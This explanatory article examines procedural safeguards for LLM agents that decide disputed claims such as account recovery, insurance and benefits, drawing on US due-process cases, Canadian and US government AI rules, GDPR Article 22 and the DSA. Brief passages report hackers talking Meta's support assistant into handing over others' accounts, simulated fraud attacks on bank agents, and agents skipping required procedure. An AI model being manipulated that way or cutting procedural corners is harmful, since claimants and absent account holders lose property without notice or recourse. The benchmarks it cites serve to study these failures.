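# Procedural safeguards for LLM agents that decide disputed claims

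## What an LLM agent does when it decides a disputed claim

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can look up records and take actions, such as resetting a password or refunding a payment, as well as write text. Companies and public agencies have begun to give these agents requests that someone may contest, such as a locked-out user's request to regain an account, a policyholder's claim for storm damage, or a worker's appeal against the refusal of a benefit. Procedural safeguards are the steps around these decisions that make mistakes less likely and easier to correct. Most come from courts and public administration and long predate computers.

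Lawyers call deciding a disputed claim adjudication. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines adjudication as "agency process for the formulation of an order", where an order is roughly any final disposition of a matter other than making a general rule. This definition covers only government agencies. Under a broader working definition, which also fits a company's help desk, the decider finds facts about a particular case, applies a rule to them, and imposes the outcome on someone.

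A support agent can do all of this without anyone calling it a decision. Meta's *Customer support* page says its AI assistant on Facebook helps people regain access to an account and change their contact information. When Meta (2026) announced the assistant's global rollout, it promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. So Meta treats disabling an account as a decision that someone may want to appeal. It treats giving control of an account to the person asking for it as support, even though this takes the account away from the other person if two people want it.

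A deciding agent is an LLM agent whose output settles a disputed claim, whether or not a person approves it. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the agent and is responsible for its decisions. The claimant is the person who asks the agent to decide in their favour.

Suppose that four days ago someone changed the recovery email on a small shop's social media account, which is the address where the platform sends password resets. The shop's founder writes to the platform's support agent and says the change was fraud. A former partner also writes, and says the two of them had agreed to transfer the account. The platform's log can show when the address changed, but not whether the two agreed to a transfer.

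Agents already work on several kinds of dispute like this one, with varying amounts of human control. Meta has started to offer its assistant to people who need to recover an account, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada. Allianz has used a group of agents since July 2025 to process small Australian insurance claims for spoiled food. Nevada has a tool that drafts decisions on unemployment appeals. Visa handled 106 million payment disputes in 2025 (Visa, 2026), and its new AI tools write merchants' responses and summarise documents for the bank staff who decide. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) have a product they call an "AI arbitrator", which handles construction disputes on documents alone. A human arbitrator revises and authorises each award.

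### The parts of one decision

*τ-bench* (2024), an early test of customer-service agents, set a pattern that later tests have kept. The agent gets a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other parts exist only as text. For instance, an airline's baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership status, and the agent has to work out the number of paid bags and enter it. The customer cannot see the agent's tool calls or their results.

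*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools by what they do to a case: read, check, draft, notice and submit. In one simulated task, a customer says that a cash machine paid out $60 but the bank debited $100. The table shows this task beside the shop's account.

| Step | Cash-machine dispute | The shop's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Correct a $40 error | The founder wants the old recovery email back; the former partner wants the new one to stay |
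| Identity check | A tool reads whether the customer has logged in | Is each writer the person they say they are? |
| Evidence | The bank's customer, account and transaction records | The log of the change, and any messages or papers the two can produce |
| Rule | Regulation E (the US rule on errors in electronic payments) and the bank's own policy | The platform's terms on who may control an account |
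| Finding | A tool classifies the error | Did the founder agree to the transfer? |
| Action | The agent drafts a dispute and the surrounding software files it | Restore the old address, keep the new one, or freeze the account |
| Message | The agent says that the bank needs written confirmation, and where to send it | Tell both people what happened and why |

The steps can come in a different order. In the bank's case, the customer has to receive the message about written confirmation before the agent asks them to approve the draft.

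The finding is the easiest step to overlook because it may be a single tool call with an ordinary name, such as "classify_eft_error" in the cash-machine task. That task ends once the dispute is filed, before the bank decides who gets the $40, but the classification will influence what the bank does next.

An agent can also easily confuse checking someone's identity with deciding their claim. In *FraudBench*, a test in which simulated fraudsters talk to a bank's agent, Pai and Xian (2026) write that "authentication is not authorization", meaning that a customer who has proved who they are can still ask for something they have no right to. The former partner may pass every identity check the platform has, but that would not show whether the founder agreed to anything.

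A deployer can put an action gate between the agent's finding and its action. The gate is a fixed check in ordinary software that must pass before the agent's tool call takes effect, whatever the agent concluded. In Yu and colleagues' default set-up, the agent has no tool for filing a dispute. The software files the draft only if the customer has confirmed it and the details match. *KC-Bench* (2026) recommends fixed checks of this sort for identity and permissions. Agents in its simulated shop failed to notice names and email addresses that did not match.

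Some deployers divide the steps among several agents. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a storm that cuts the power to a home in Adelaide and spoils 250 Australian dollars' worth of food. One agent checks that the policy covers spoilage, another confirms that there was a storm, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth calculates the payment. An audit agent then summarizes their findings for a human, who makes the payment decision. The human review starts less than five minutes after the claim is filed. Because the reviewer is given a summary, how much they decide for themselves depends on whether they check the findings themselves.

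### Who is on the other side

Disputes differ in who stands to lose, and three settings cover most of what agents now handle.

When a claimant seeks a refund, insurance payment or other benefit from the deployer, the deployer is both a party to the dispute and its judge. The deployer loses money if the agent is too generous, and claimants don't get what they are owed if it is too strict.

When a claimant wants something that another person has, the deployer may have little at stake, and the person with the most to lose may be an absent party, someone the decision affects but whom the agent is not talking to. An example is the present holder of an account that someone else claims. If only the founder had written in, the former partner would be the absent party, and the agent would have had only the founder's side of the story and a request to act on it. In the shop's case both have written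 in, but nothing in an ordinary support system ensures that both sides will.

In the remaining setting, the deployer accuses someone. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people who had applied for unemployment benefits of fraud and was wrong 93% of the time, according to figures cited in *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). An accusation can also arise during an ordinary request. In one test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asks for a refund, gives an email and billing address that match the records, and so passes the identity check. The agent then finds a "critical" internal risk level, a watchlist flag and notes about past refunds. Each of these rules out a refund, and the policy forbids the agent to mention them, so it should tell the customer only that the case needs specialised review. There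 can be good reasons to hide a fraud signal from a fraudster, but an honest customer would not know that the shop suspects them and so could not say that the notes are wrong.

### Wrongful grants and wrongful denials

A wrongful grant is a decision for a claimant who was not entitled to it. For example, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that hackers got into other people's Instagram accounts that year by asking Meta's assistant to change the email address. A wrongful denial is a decision against a claimant who was entitled to what they asked for.

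With the evidence held fixed, reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose that a platform gets 1,000 recovery requests, 950 from real owners and 50 from impostors (the numbers are invented). If it asks for two personal details, 930 owners and 20 impostors might get through, which makes 20 wrongful denials and 20 wrongful grants. If it also asks for an identity document, 850 owners and 4 impostors might get through. The added requirement prevents 16 wrongful grants but causes 80 more wrongful denials. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and how easily someone can reverse it. US courts weigh similar factors with a balancing test. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, and much of fair procedure is a way to get it, such as asking the former partner for proof of the agreement.

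Reports of success tend to leave out claims granted to the wrong person. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports a relative rise of more than 30% in successful recoveries of hacked accounts in the US and Canada. To judge that figure, readers would also need to know how many accounts went to the wrong person. Tests built around attackers leave out honest claimants instead. The four models that Pai and Xian tested handled between 49% and 65% of fraud attempts safely, but the test included no honest customers. Pai and Xian expect more cautious agents to turn away more honest customers, but have not yet measured this.

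Public benefits in the US have suffered from both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11% of the unemployment insurance paid out during the pandemic, or $100 billion, was fraudulent. They also report that in 2023 agencies mishandled nearly half of all denials of food assistance or gave inadequate notice of them. That figure includes people who were rightly refused but poorly notified, so it is not a rate of wrongful denial. A deployer can choose to guard more heavily against one error than the other. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, potential rejections of the Australian food-spoilage claims go to experienced claims handlers, which guards against wrongful denial in particular.

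### The five elements of fair procedure

Legal systems differ in the details, but fair procedure has five basic elements: notice, a chance to be heard, an impartial decision-maker, reasons, and review.

Notice means informing an affected person of what is alleged or decided, the basis for it, and what they can do about it. The former partner needs to know that the founder has alleged fraud, so a message with only "we are reviewing your account" is not enough. A chance to be heard means that both the founder and the former partner can answer with evidence while the answer can still change the result. Meta's assistant typically responds in under five seconds, and an agent that acted that quickly would finish before an absent party had opened the message.

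An impartial decider has no stake in who wins, which is a difficult standard for any agent that takes its instructions from one of the parties. A test prompt in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) gives a bank's customer-service agent the goal of protecting the bank's profitability and, in the next line, the goal of resolving issues fairly. A real deployer could easily write a similar prompt without noticing the conflict.

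By giving reasons, the agent tells the losing party which facts and which rule decided the case. Reasons matter more with an agent than with a clerk at a counter, because the person affected cannot see which records the agent looked up. Review means someone else can reexamine and change the decision. If the agent restores the founder's email and the former partner then produces a signed agreement, the partner needs a way to submit it for review.

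The usual argument for procedural safeguards is accuracy. Due process exists to protect people from what the commentary in Chan Robles' *Procedural Due Process* calls "mistaken or unjustified" losses, by letting them contest the basis of the decision. A second argument is that people care how an organisation treats them as well as what they get. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) makes this point about customers with complaints, drawing on earlier research into how firms recover from bad service.

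Agents that reach the right result often fail to follow the required procedure. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 simulated tasks in banking, insurance, government benefits and three other regulated fields, and scored outcome and process separately. The agents got the outcome right in 69% of the 840 runs, but got both outcome and process right in only 14%. A deployer that checked only outcomes would therefore have accepted 466 runs, more than half, with a failed process. In government benefits, the agents got the outcome right in 84% of runs and both right in 4%. The scoring was strict, with one missed requirement failing the whole run, and an LLM did much of the grading. A software-engineering expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the grader's "process failed" verdicts, so grading mistakes probably do not explain most of the gap. None of the seven models was among the strongest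 of late 2026.

### What binds a government and what binds a firm

The US Constitution requires public agencies to follow parts of this procedure. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which centrally means notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. This duty matters for AI because government uses AI widely. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory in which federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", though many of these will have nothing to do with deciding claims.

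Private firms have no such duty, even when they are large and hard to avoid. In October 1971 a private utility, Metropolitan Edison, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three, holding that the company owed its customers no constitutional hearing even though it was a state-regulated monopoly providing an essential service, as Time reported. According to Jurman (1976), in *Constitutional Law*, the Court found Pennsylvania's connection with the cut-off too weak to make it the state's own act. *State Action Doctrine* explains the reasoning behind the rule, which is that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, and that government can then control private parties through statutes and other civil law.

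So a firm's duties come from elsewhere, including statutes and the regulations under them. Under Regulation E, for example, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer during the call and give the address. Other duties come from contract, either the terms of service or a separate agreement. The AI arbitrator has authority over a construction dispute only if both parties agree to its use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Consumer law adds general bans on unfair or deceptive conduct, which could apply to a platform that advertises an appeal but never reads the appeals it gets.

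Because the platform is private, neither the founder nor the former partner can demand a hearing under the Constitution. They can rely on the platform's terms, general consumer law, and any statute that covers social media accounts. If the dispute were about a debit from the shop owner's personal bank account, Regulation E would provide a set procedure for resolving it.

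## Deciding how much procedure a dispute needs

Few people would hold a hearing over a $20 refund or accept a five-second decision about their only income. US courts have had to work out how much procedure the disputes in between need, mostly in cases about public benefits. Their rulings don't bind the platform in the shop's dispute, but their reasoning is useful to any decider with limited resources.

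### Two cases about stopping benefits

When New York City wanted to stop someone's welfare payments in the late 1960s, a caseworker discussed doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official sided with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing in person only after the payments had stopped.

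In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city could not constitutionally cut off someone's welfare before letting them speak to the official who decided and question the witnesses against them. The main reason was that someone wrongly cut off may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person who is looking for food is badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. The majority also thought that letters were a poor substitute for talking, because many recipients could not write effectively and a letter-writer cannot see which points trouble the official and respond to them. So the city had to hold a hearing before the cut-off, with notice, oral evidence, questions to witnesses, an impartial decider and stated reasons. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to supply one.

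Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people even when it believed they had defrauded it. The majority accepted that the city would probably never get that money back. Black also complained that nothing in the decision showed how the interests would be balanced in the next case.

The Court tried to supply that six years later. A worker named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read his questionnaire and two medical reports, wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough to show he was disabled, and his benefits ended that summer. He could still have a hearing, but the wait between a cut-off and a decision after a hearing was more than a year. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went against him, and set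 out three factors to weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that further safeguards would cost.

On the first factor, the majority thought wrongly cutting off disability benefits would usually do less harm than in *Goldberg*, because the benefits did not depend on financial need. On the second, the decision normally depended on doctors' written reports, where a hearing adds less than when someone may be lying. On the third, the government would have to pay for the hearings and for benefits to ineligible people until the hearings were held, and that money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

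Justice Brennan called the first of these points speculative. Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The majority answered that courts should fit procedure to "the generality of cases", not to rare exceptions. A deployer that sets its procedure by type of dispute likewise risks giving too little procedure to people like Eldridge. It can reduce the risk by letting people show that their case is exceptional, for instance because they would lose their home if the decision were wrong.

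New York's welfare recipients and Eldridge would all have got a hearing eventually. The two cases are about whether it had to come before they lost their benefits. On that question, the shop's dispute looks more like *Goldberg* in one respect, because it depends on what two people agreed and which of them is telling the truth.

### What a hearing can contain

A hearing can be anything from an exchange of messages to something close to a trial. A year before *Mathews*, the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly listed the elements of a hearing in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), roughly from most to least important. The legal scholar Peter Strauss, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Procedural due process rights (administrative state)*, says the list remains influential for both its contents and its order. The right-hand column applies the list to the shop.

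| Friendly's element | For the former partner |
| --- | --- |
| An unbiased decider | The agent has no instruction to favour the bigger advertiser |
| Notice of the proposed action and its grounds | A message says that the founder alleges fraud and wants the old address back |
| A chance to argue against it | The partner can reply before anything changes |
| A right to present evidence, including witnesses | The partner can upload the agreement, or name someone who saw it |
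| A right to know the opposing evidence | The partner can read what the founder sent |
| A right to cross-examine | The partner can put questions to the founder |
| A decision based only on the evidence presented | The agent does not rely on a risk score that neither person knows about |
| A chance to have a lawyer | A lawyer can write on the partner's behalf |
| A record of the evidence | The platform keeps the log, messages and documents |
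| Written findings and reasons | The platform explains which facts it found, and why |

Courts insist on the first three rows whenever due process applies, and decide case by case about the rest.

Friendly ranked safeguards by importance rather than cost, and using an LLM agent changes the costs. Keeping a record and writing out findings used to take up much of an official's day. Software can now do both at almost no cost, though the written reasons may be inaccurate. Cross-examination still needs two people to turn up or write back. A deployer therefore shouldn't just add safeguards in Friendly's order until the money runs out.

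### The test as an inequality

The three factors in *Mathews* can be put as a sum, though the Court did not write it that way. Let p₀ be the probability of a wrong decision under the present procedure, p₁ the probability with the safeguard added, L the loss from a wrong decision, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. Add the safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose a human review costs $15 and cuts wrongful transfers of accounts from 6% to 2%. (These numbers and the others in this part are illustrative.) On an account worth $4,000, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × $4,000 = $160, well above its cost. If it had the same effect on a $20 refund, it would save 80 cents. The review breaks even when the disputed amount is $15 ÷ 0.04 = $375.

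The inputs are harder to get right than the arithmetic. L has to include everyone's losses, and a private deployer's most likely mistake is to count only its own. The platform pays the $15, but the former partner bears most of the $4,000. A platform that counted only its own losses, perhaps an angry complaint and one lost user, would skip the review.

Claimants also bear part of C. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) describes how work requirements in US welfare, which Congress tightened in 1996, left many recipients to choose between missing a hearing and risking their jobs by missing work. If attending a hearing costs claimants a day's pay, the hearing is worth less to them than the written procedure suggests.

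The error rate p₀ is even harder to estimate. In *Mathews*, Eldridge's supporters said that 58.6% of decisions were reversed, and the government said 3.3%. Both figures were based on real reversals, but the higher one covered only decisions that people had appealed after a first reconsideration. The lower one was a share of all denials and left out the mistakes that the agency corrected at reconsideration, which took a median of two months. Including those corrections raises the rate to 12.2%. None of the three figures includes people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed, so a deployer that wants to know p₀ has to check a random sample of all its decisions.

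Safeguards also reduce each other's value. If a second $15 review would cut wrongful transfers from 2% to 1.5%, it would save only $20 on the $4,000 account, and $5 on a $1,000 account where the first review saved $40. Someone who compared each safeguard with having none could approve a dozen and end up with a procedure nobody can complete. Caputo gives an example from rulemaking, where procedure has built up over decades. US regulators took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-quality standard.

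### Losses that are unequal, permanent or repeated

The simple inequality includes only one kind of error. In the earlier example of 1,000 recovery requests, asking for an identity document prevented 16 wrongful grants but caused 80 wrongful denials. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, asking for the document is worthwhile only if a wrongful grant does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful denial. That may well be true if a shop sells through the account and an honest owner who is denied only has to try again the next day. It probably isn't true if someone uses the account to collect unemployment benefit.

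An error does less harm if someone can undo it. Suppose that nine times out of ten the platform returns a wrongly transferred account after ten days, during which the shop loses $50 a day, and that otherwise the shop loses the $4,000 account for good. The expected loss from a wrongful transfer is then 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $4,000 = $850, and the $15 review is worth $34 instead of $160. So a reliable way of reversing decisions can replace some of the checking beforehand. The Court in *Mathews* relied on this, since Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, although back pay replaces lost income and doesn't return a repossessed house. An interim measure, such as a bank's provisional credit or a freeze on the account, can also reduce the loss by limiting the harm done while the dispute is open.

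Repetition is the most important factor for software. Suppose an agent decides 100,000 claims a year and misreads one kind of payslip, which makes 3% of its decisions wrong at an average loss of $400. Those 3,000 wrong decisions lose $1.2 million a year. A hundred clerks making unrelated mistakes could produce the same total, so correlation does not by itself raise the expected loss, but it changes which safeguards work. A $50,000 test before launch, with an even chance of exposing the flaw so the deployer can fix it, would reduce expected losses that year by $600,000, or $6 a claim, at a cost of 50 cents a claim. Having the same model review each case would help very little, because it would probably misread the payslip again. If all 3,000 people appeal at once, the appeal system may fail too.

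Courts that balance interests one case at a time can easily miss a fault that affects thousands of people. A claimant who has lost $400 will not pay an expert thousands of dollars to find the fault in a program, even though 2,999 other people have the same problem. For similar reasons, Ho and colleagues argue that testing the system is itself part of due process.

### The dignity objection

If a platform could show that hearing from the absent party never changed the result, it should stop asking for their side under the inequality. Many people would still feel that the former partner had been wronged, because the platform took something from them without letting them speak.

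In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw objects that the *Mathews* test puts questions of technique ahead of questions of value. He wants the Court to systematically consider the different theories of value behind due process. One such value is dignity, which the *Goldberg* majority mentioned as a reason for the state to keep providing aid to people who qualify. It is hard to find dignity among the three *Mathews* factors.

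A defender of balancing could reply that procedure for one person uses up time that others are waiting for. Someone who waits five months for benefits because the agency is busy holding hearings also has a complaint about dignity. This reply is better than adding the insult of being ignored to L as one more loss. Nobody knows what number to give that insult, and anyone who thinks a hearing is owed as a matter of respect will deny that a large enough saving can justify denying one.

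*Mathews* used balancing only to settle the timing and form of a hearing. The majority repeated that some form of hearing must come before a person finally loses property, and described notice of the case and a chance to meet it as the essence of due process. A deployer can copy this by guaranteeing notice, a chance to answer and reasons in every contested decision that takes something from a person, and using the inequality only to decide on further safeguards. For an LLM agent, this minimum costs little money but takes time, since the founder has to wait while the former partner has a fair chance to reply.

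### The same rights for every use of AI, or more rights for more risk

There has been a similar argument in US policy on AI in government. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for notice and explanation whenever an automated system is in use and, where appropriate, a right to opt out. A 2023 draft memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, would have required minimum practices for any AI that "meaningfully" influenced a decision about benefits. These included human consideration, public consultation and, where practicable, an opt-out.

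Uniform rights are attractive because people can learn them once and rely on them. Under a tiered system, people's rights depend on someone else's judgment about the tier. Often the deployer makes that judgment, and it saves money by choosing a low tier.

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, think it is a mistake to require the same safeguards for every use of AI. They list nine ways to use AI on an unemployment claim, ordered by probable influence on the result. These range from collecting documents into a single file and turning scanned pages into text, through chatbots, fraud flags and preliminary decisions for a human to review, to letting the system decide alone. If a program that spots blank forms counts as AI review, and many people opt out of it, the agency must run two systems side by side and everyone waits longer. Delays are already a serious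 problem. States paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but fewer than 60% when applications surged.

The figures show that the human system was in trouble, but not how many people would opt out. The argument about running two systems depends on that number being large, and it is also weaker against a narrower opt-out that covers decisions but not clerical tools.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about agents that decide claims. Martin and colleagues accept that the draft's protections may suit autonomous systems like Michigan's fraud detector, and they want scrutiny to rise with a system's autonomy. An agent whose output settles a claim is at or near the most autonomous end of their range, where both sides want strong safeguards. The two sides still disagree about the middle of the range, particularly agents that formally only draft or summarise for a human.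 Such an agent appears to have little autonomy, but if reviewers accept its draft 99 times in 100 without opening the file, it is deciding most of the cases. A deployer should therefore place it on the range according to what reviewers actually do. Martin and colleagues themselves warn about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### Two official schemes

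Since 2019, Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has graded federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible, Level III effects are high and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high and irreversible.

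The US scheme uses a single threshold. Martin and colleagues found OMB's earlier memorandum, finished in March 2024, improved but still binary, since a system either affected rights and triggered the full set of safeguards, or it didn't. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and kept that structure. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then follow seven minimum practices, which no longer include the opt-out: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and consultation with users and the public.

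| | Canada's directive | OMB memorandum M-25-21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | Four levels, by severity and reversibility | High-impact or not |
| Human role | At Levels I and II the system may decide alone; at III and IV a person makes the final decision | Oversight suited to the use, with no general rule that a person makes the final decision |
| Explanation or challenge | Explanation of a denial on request at Level II, and automatically at III and IV; information about recourse at every level | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
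| Senior control | The head of the department approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) approves Level IV | An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, with written reasons |

If a Canadian department's system is at Level III, a person must make any decision to refuse benefits. A US agency could let a high-impact system refuse them and offer human review afterwards, if no other law prohibits it. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ in the same way on whether a hearing must come before benefits are cut off.

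The US threshold excludes most systems. In the federal inventory that Caputo cites, agencies classed only about one use in eight as high-impact. An agency can also read "principal basis" narrowly. If its LLM agent writes a recommendation for an official to sign, the agency could say that the official's judgment is the basis for the decision. Canada's directive avoids some of that argument because it covers systems that assist a decision as well as those that make one.

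## Finding which legal duties apply

Canada's directive and the OMB memorandum bind only Canadian and US government bodies. For everyone else, the duties depend on where the affected people are, which sector the dispute belongs to, how seriously the decision affects them, and whether a person really made it. The last two factors matter under most of the laws below, and the most widely copied wording is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

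The GDPR has applied since 2018 to firms and public bodies in the EU, and to firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

### How serious the effect has to be

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights, including rights under a contract. In guidelines last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators gave cancelling a contract and refusing housing benefit as examples. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's examples are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human involvement. The regulators also consider how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes someone from something important.

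Refusing a $20 refund would normally fall short of this threshold, while stopping unemployment benefit clearly meets it. Decisions about social media accounts fall in between. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X for automatically restricting the reach of his account. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found the effect significant because he used the account professionally. On that reasoning, a founder who sells through an account has a good argument that losing it meets the threshold, but the argument is weak for a personal account with few followers.

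The GDPR protects only human beings, so if a company owns the shop, it has no rights under Article 22. The founder would have to show that the decision affected them personally.

### When a decision is solely automated

A deployer can't escape Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", but under the EU regulators' guidelines, a human counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider all the relevant data. This is usually called meaningful human involvement.

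The Amsterdam courts applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged the drivers, and Uber said employees in its risk team then examined the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision, and Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge. The court again ruled largely for the drivers in a parallel case about automated fraud scores and pay deductions at Ola, another ride-hailing firm.

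A deployer that says a human made the decision has to be able to prove what that human did. In the Uber case, the company's failure to talk to the drivers was part of the evidence against it. If a platform's reviewer asks the former partner for their side and reads the answer, that exchange gives the partner a hearing and helps show that the reviewer made the decision.

A company can also unintentionally make a decision in the legal sense by supplying a score that someone else acts on. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. In Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case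 had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would otherwise have had no duty to explain it.

The judges set no percentage for "strongly". Their reasoning could easily extend beyond credit. If a platform buys fraud scores from a vendor and its staff freeze every account that scores above 90, the vendor is probably making automated decisions. The same is probably true of an agent whose recommendations staff almost always follow.

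If human involvement is meaningful, with a competent person really making the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies and the affected person loses the right to contest the decision under it. The GDPR has no general right to challenge a human's decision, so the former partner could have fewer rights against a hasty employee than against an agent.

### What Article 22 requires

The Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it. Legal scholars had disagreed about whether it was a prohibition or only a right to object. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that the choice has far-reaching consequences for both the people affected and the organisations that use such systems. The prohibition means that a deployer needs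 a legal ground before using its agent. If people only had a right to object, the deployer could use the agent until someone complained, and people who never learned that software had made the decision wouldn't complain.

A deployer may automate a significant decision only if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or EU or national law authorises it. Public agencies will mostly need legal authorisation. Consent works poorly in a two-sided dispute, because the former partner has little reason to agree to a process that may take the account away. The platform would probably rely on its contract with the account holder, but it would then have to determine who the account holder is.

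A deployer that relies on contract or consent must offer at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to a general objection. An employee who rereads the file and repeats the answer has intervened, but the partner has barely contested the decision unless they could challenge its grounds and get a response.

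Article 22 does not require any of this to happen before the decision takes effect. The platform could restore the founder's email address at once and let the partner contest the decision afterwards, so the protection is closer to what Eldridge got than to what New York's welfare recipients got.

People can't contest a decision well if they don't know how it was made. In Case C-203/22, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If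 a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers automated decisions under Article 22 and is hard to satisfy with an LLM agent. The agent can always write a fluent rationale, but the rationale may not describe what led to the result. The judges' suggestion is easier to check because a deployer can rerun the case with one fact changed and see whether the outcome changes.

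### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The existing text starts with a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. The proposed text instead sets out when such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

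More importantly for deployers, the Commission's proposal would allow automation under the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. On a strict reading of the current exception, automation is "necessary" for a contract only if a human could not do the job, and a human could nearly always decide who owns an account.

Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, resisted the change of structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change. A later Council draft from June, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory text keeps the looser reading of "necessary", with the condition that a deployer choosing between equally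 effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations can begin only once Parliament has adopted its own, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). A June draft in Parliament largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, as MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December 2026 a deployer still has to comply with the original text, so building a system whose legality depends on the looser reading of "necessary" would be risky.

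### EU rules on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, appears to fit the shop's case. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user specific reasons when it suspends or closes their account, hides their posts or stops their payments. The reasons must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, which may not be decided solely by automated means. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

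But these duties apply only when the platform restricts a user because something the user provided was illegal or broke the platform's terms. If the platform closed the shop's account for selling counterfeit handbags, all three articles would apply. If the platform gives the account to the founder because it believes the partner took it, it has decided who owns the account. The content may be acceptable, so the articles may not apply. The partner could argue that the platform treated the new recovery email as false information that broke its terms. That argument might work, but it stretches provisions written for content moderation.

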